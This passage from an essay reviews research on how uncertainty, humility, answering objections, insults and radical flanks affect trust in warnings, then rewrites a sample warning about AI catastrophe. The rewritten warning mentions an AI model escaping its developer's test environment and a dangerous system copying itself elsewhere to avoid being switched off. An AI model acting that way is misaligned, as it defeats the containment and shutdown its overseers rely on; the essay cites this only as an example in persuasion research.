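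How much doubt a warning should express may also depend on what the listener knows. In *Too sure or not sure enough?*, Strydhorst and Landrum (2026) gave Americans journalism that described brain imaging either as full of uncertainty or as close to a breakthrough. They suggest that trust may depend on whether scientists' uncertainty matches what knowledgeable readers can tolerate. AI researchers may expect more doubt than the public does because many of them remember earlier promises that failed, but this is a guess, since the study did not test them.

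### Protection against being wrong

The main benefit of admitting doubt may come later, when new evidence arrives. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment in which participants heard a government representative talk about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked, then learned that the vaccines worked less well than he had said. Trust in him generally fell, but it fell less among people whose first message had admitted uncertainty. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues found that admitting uncertainty also limited the loss of trust in an experiment with 800 people, in which a health authority announced that a new vaccine had no link with inflammation of the heart muscle and the finding then changed.

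This matters for anyone who gives a date for a catastrophe. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a speaker is a good judge of AI risk and that he is a bad judge who worries about something that won't happen. If the speaker said there was a 90% chance of catastrophe within ten years and nothing happens, the chance that he was a good judge falls to:

0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 9%

If he had said 10%, it would be:

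0.9 / (0.9 + 1) ≈ 47%

So the speaker who said 10% keeps nearly all his credibility, and the one who said 90% loses most of it. This gives someone who believes 10% a reason not to talk as if a catastrophe were certain, though it doesn't justify saying 10% when one believes 90%.

### Experts who admit they could be wrong

Intellectual humility is the awareness that your own knowledge and beliefs may be limited or mistaken. In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues ran five studies of it with a total of 2,034 Americans. In one, 317 people read about Susan Moore, a fictional scientist testing a treatment for long COVID. A colleague described her as "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something" in the humble version and "not afraid to assert what she knows" in the arrogant version. A neutral version did not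 describe her character.

| Description of the scientist | Trust in her (1 to 7) | Belief in her research (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Humble | 6.43 | 4.85 |
| Neutral | 6.17 | 5.00 |
| Arrogant | 5.62 | 4.45 |

Describing the researcher as humble made little difference compared with saying nothing about her character, but describing her as arrogant lowered trust (d ≈ 0.6) and belief in her findings (d ≈ 0.5). The effect on belief is notable because most experiments on speakers measure only what people think of the speaker.

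The effect on belief may be smaller than this study suggests. The researchers excluded people who failed to notice how the article described her, which probably made the differences larger. In the next study, about a psychologist who recommended talking to political opponents, arrogance again lowered trust. Belief was only 0.19 points lower than with the neutral version, and that difference could have been due to chance. In a fourth study, which had no neutral version, 36% of people asked for information about plant-rich diets after reading about a humble climate scientist, compared with 21% after reading about an arrogant one.

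In these studies somebody else described the scientist. The last study tested what scientists can say for themselves. A sample of 679 people, matched to the US census, read an interview with a scientist who had found that taking a break from social media is good for people. She was seen as equally trustworthy whether or not she expressed humility, and in every version she scored above 6 out of 7. Belief in the research depended on what she admitted:

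- nothing: 5.39
- that her own predictions had been wrong and she had changed her mind: 5.32
- limits of her methods: 5.02
- limits of her results: 4.89

Describing the limits of the results lowered belief by about half a standard deviation (d ≈ 0.5). Koetke and colleagues call this a backfire, but it may be what good communication should do. Someone who learns that a finding might not apply to everybody ought to be a little less sure of it. A speaker who hides the limits to avoid this drop is asking for more belief than the evidence justifies.

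Admitting a past mistake had no measurable downside, which may be useful to people who warn about AI. Many researchers once thought that human-level AI was a century away. A researcher who says "I used to think so too, and these are the results that changed my mind" both admits a mistake and gives evidence.

### Raising and answering objections

Daniel O'Keefe, who later co-wrote the review of 30 choices in writing a message, published a meta-analysis in 1999 of 107 comparisons between one-sided and two-sided messages. One-sided messages give only the speaker's own arguments, while two-sided messages also mention the arguments against. Two-sided messages that answered the objections were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages, by an r of about 0.08. Those that left the objections unanswered were slightly less persuasive, by about 0.05. The gain from answering objections is about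 as large as the loss from giving commands.

For AI, the obvious objection to answer is that people can always switch a dangerous system off, since safety researchers and academics in Field's survey disagreed sharply about it. A speaker who leaves it out doesn't address the concern of the people he most needs to persuade. O'Keefe's figures suggest that he would do better to find an answer before raising the objection.

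The figures are averages over many subjects, and audiences may react more strongly when they already know the objections. An engineer who hears no mention of the off switch may conclude that the speaker hasn't thought about it. This is an inference, but it fits the wider finding that experts judge warnings about AI largely by their arguments.

### Insults and strong adjectives

König and Jucks (2019), in *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information*, summarize their earlier experiment on hostile language in scientific debates about health. One version of a scientist's criticism mentioned "a series of methodological mistakes", and the other "a series of really dumb methodological mistakes". People rated the neutral speaker as more trustworthy and the information as more credible. The versions differed only in the insult, which seems to have made people doubt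 the content as well as the speaker.

That is some of the best evidence on how hostility affects whether people are believed. But insulting someone's work differs from accusing them of endangering others. "Gambling with our lives" might seem more justified than "really dumb", or it might be more offensive.

König and Jucks's newer experiment tested another kind of strong language, enthusiasm, which they expected to make a speaker more convincing. They had 270 German students read a forum post about how researchers had combined brain scans with AI to work out what people were looking at. One version added nine enthusiastic remarks, such as calling a result "simply groundbreaking". Readers of that version thought the author was more manipulative and less knowledgeable, and his information less credible.

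The author introduced himself as a university scientist or as a lobbyist for the imaging industry. Enthusiasm lowered ratings of the scientist's integrity and goodwill, but not of the lobbyist's. Perhaps people expect a lobbyist to promote things, and are put off when a scientist does.

If the same applies to alarm, words like "insane" and "reckless" would damage a scientist's credibility more than a campaigner's. But the climate scientist who wrote "I am extremely scared" in a blog post lost no credibility with American readers. People may trust someone who expresses fear about a danger more than someone who expresses excitement about a product. Nine remarks in one short post may also have been too many.

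The LessWrong discussion of Soares's essay contains a small example of how an AI researcher reacted to an accusation. Some readers had compared people who work at AI companies with Nazi officials, and an alignment researcher at OpenAI objected. The researcher took the risk from AI very seriously and was open to talking with people who disagreed, but would "draw the line" at such comparisons. The accusation ended the conversation with someone who already accepted the danger. It doesn't seem to have made that person doubt the danger, though a sceptic might have reacted differently.

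### Do confrontational groups help or hurt moderate ones?

The same OpenAI researcher argued that radicals often hurt their causes, including animal rights and climate action. A confrontational campaign could hurt a cause by making everyone in it look extreme. It could also help by making moderate campaigners look reasonable in comparison, which sociologists call a *radical flank effect*.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested whether a radical group changes support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group, which was radical in some versions. They supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.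 The moderate group was identical in every version, so the increase in support came from the contrast between the groups, which made the moderate group seem less radical and led people to identify with it more.

A British study looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022, activists from the climate group Just Stop Oil climbed onto structures over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic over several days. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from about 50% to about 53%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have become more favourable to Friends of the Earth.

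Three points is a small change, and there was no control group of people who hadn't heard about the protests. The United Nations climate conference was also meeting in Egypt that month, which alone could have raised support for environmental groups. The link with awareness of Just Stop Oil makes that explanation less likely, because the conference should have affected people whether or not they had noticed the protests.

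Both studies measured support for organizations, not belief in a danger. Someone might prefer Friends of the Earth to people who block motorways without becoming more worried about the climate. Applying the results to AI is also an inference, and it could be wrong in either direction. Most people know little about AI campaigns, so they might not distinguish a group that wants safety tests from one that wants to shame engineers. But a loud campaign for a ban might make a request for safety tests seem modest.

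The effect also depends on having two separate groups, because the moderate group gains by contrast with the confrontational one. A single speaker who calls engineers reckless and then asks them to support safety tests has no such contrast, and the engineers may still see the speaker as an accuser.

### The warning, rewritten

Suppose that a researcher has resigned from an AI company and thinks there is at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years. A warning with a command, an accusation and a claim to virtue might read:

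"There is at least a 10% chance that advanced AI will escape human control and cause a catastrophe within ten years. You must stop building it. There is no choice. The companies are gambling with our lives, which is why I resigned, as anyone with a conscience would."

Here is the same warning without them:

"I think there is at least a 10% chance that advanced AI will escape human control and cause a catastrophe within ten years. That is a judgement, because nobody can reliably calculate it. When researchers estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, most answers fall between 0% and 70%. One reason I worry is that an AI model has already got out of the closed environment where its developer was testing it. That doesn't prove the next escape will be a disaster, but it does show that developers can't always contain what they build. We could switch off a dangerous system if we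 noticed in time and it hadn't copied itself somewhere else. I resigned from an AI company over this and gave up my shares. I now work for a group that campaigns on AI safety, which you may want to consider when weighing my view. I think governments should slow development until independent testers can check these systems."

The danger and the probability are the same as before. The table lists what changed and how well supported each change is. "Well supported" means that several studies or a meta-analysis found evidence for the change, though on other subjects and mostly among the general public.

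| Change | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The full size of the danger stays | Well supported | Frightening health messages usually persuade slightly better than milder ones |
| "You must" becomes "I think governments should" | Well supported | Commands make health messages slightly less persuasive, and most recommendations don't lower an expert's credibility |
| The switch-off objection appears, with an answer | Well supported | O'Keefe's meta-analysis; the gain is small |
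| The accusation goes | Weakly supported | An insult made information less credible in König and Jucks's health debate, but an accusation may work differently |
| "Anyone with a conscience" goes and the resignation stays | Weakly supported | People resent those who seem to judge them, and costly actions make a speaker convincing |
| The range of estimates appears | Weakly supported | Numerical ranges cost little trust, but this one also reveals disagreement among experts |
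| "Nobody has a reliable way to calculate it" appears | Weakly supported | It may lower belief now, and should protect trust if the forecast proves wrong |
| A real incident appears | Weakly supported | It worked in focus groups, and climate readers responded slightly better to methods than to testimony |
| The speaker's new job appears | Inferred | Suspicion of motive lowers trust, but scientists who acknowledge their values sometimes lose credibility too |

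For AI engineers, every row is an inference. The incident and the answer about the off switch are the additions most likely to matter to them, because they can check or argue with those parts. They would probably be the first to notice if the incident was less serious than the speaker implied.

The new version is also more than three times as long. That is fine in an article or a conversation, but few people will repeat it. Of the climate messages Vlasceanu and colleagues tested, people most wanted to share the gloomy one. A speaker with ten seconds could keep the first sentence and the incident, and save the rest for questions.

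Some speakers will feel that the rewritten warning leaves out their belief that the companies are doing wrong. They can state that belief as a separate claim after the warning. For example, "It is wrong to expose people to a risk like this without their consent" is a moral argument without a moralizing tone. Adding it may make supporters less willing to compromise later, as moral arguments did in the experiments on surveillance and hiring technology. But a listener who rejects the moral claim can still accept that the danger is real, which is harder when one sentence contains both the warning and the accusation.
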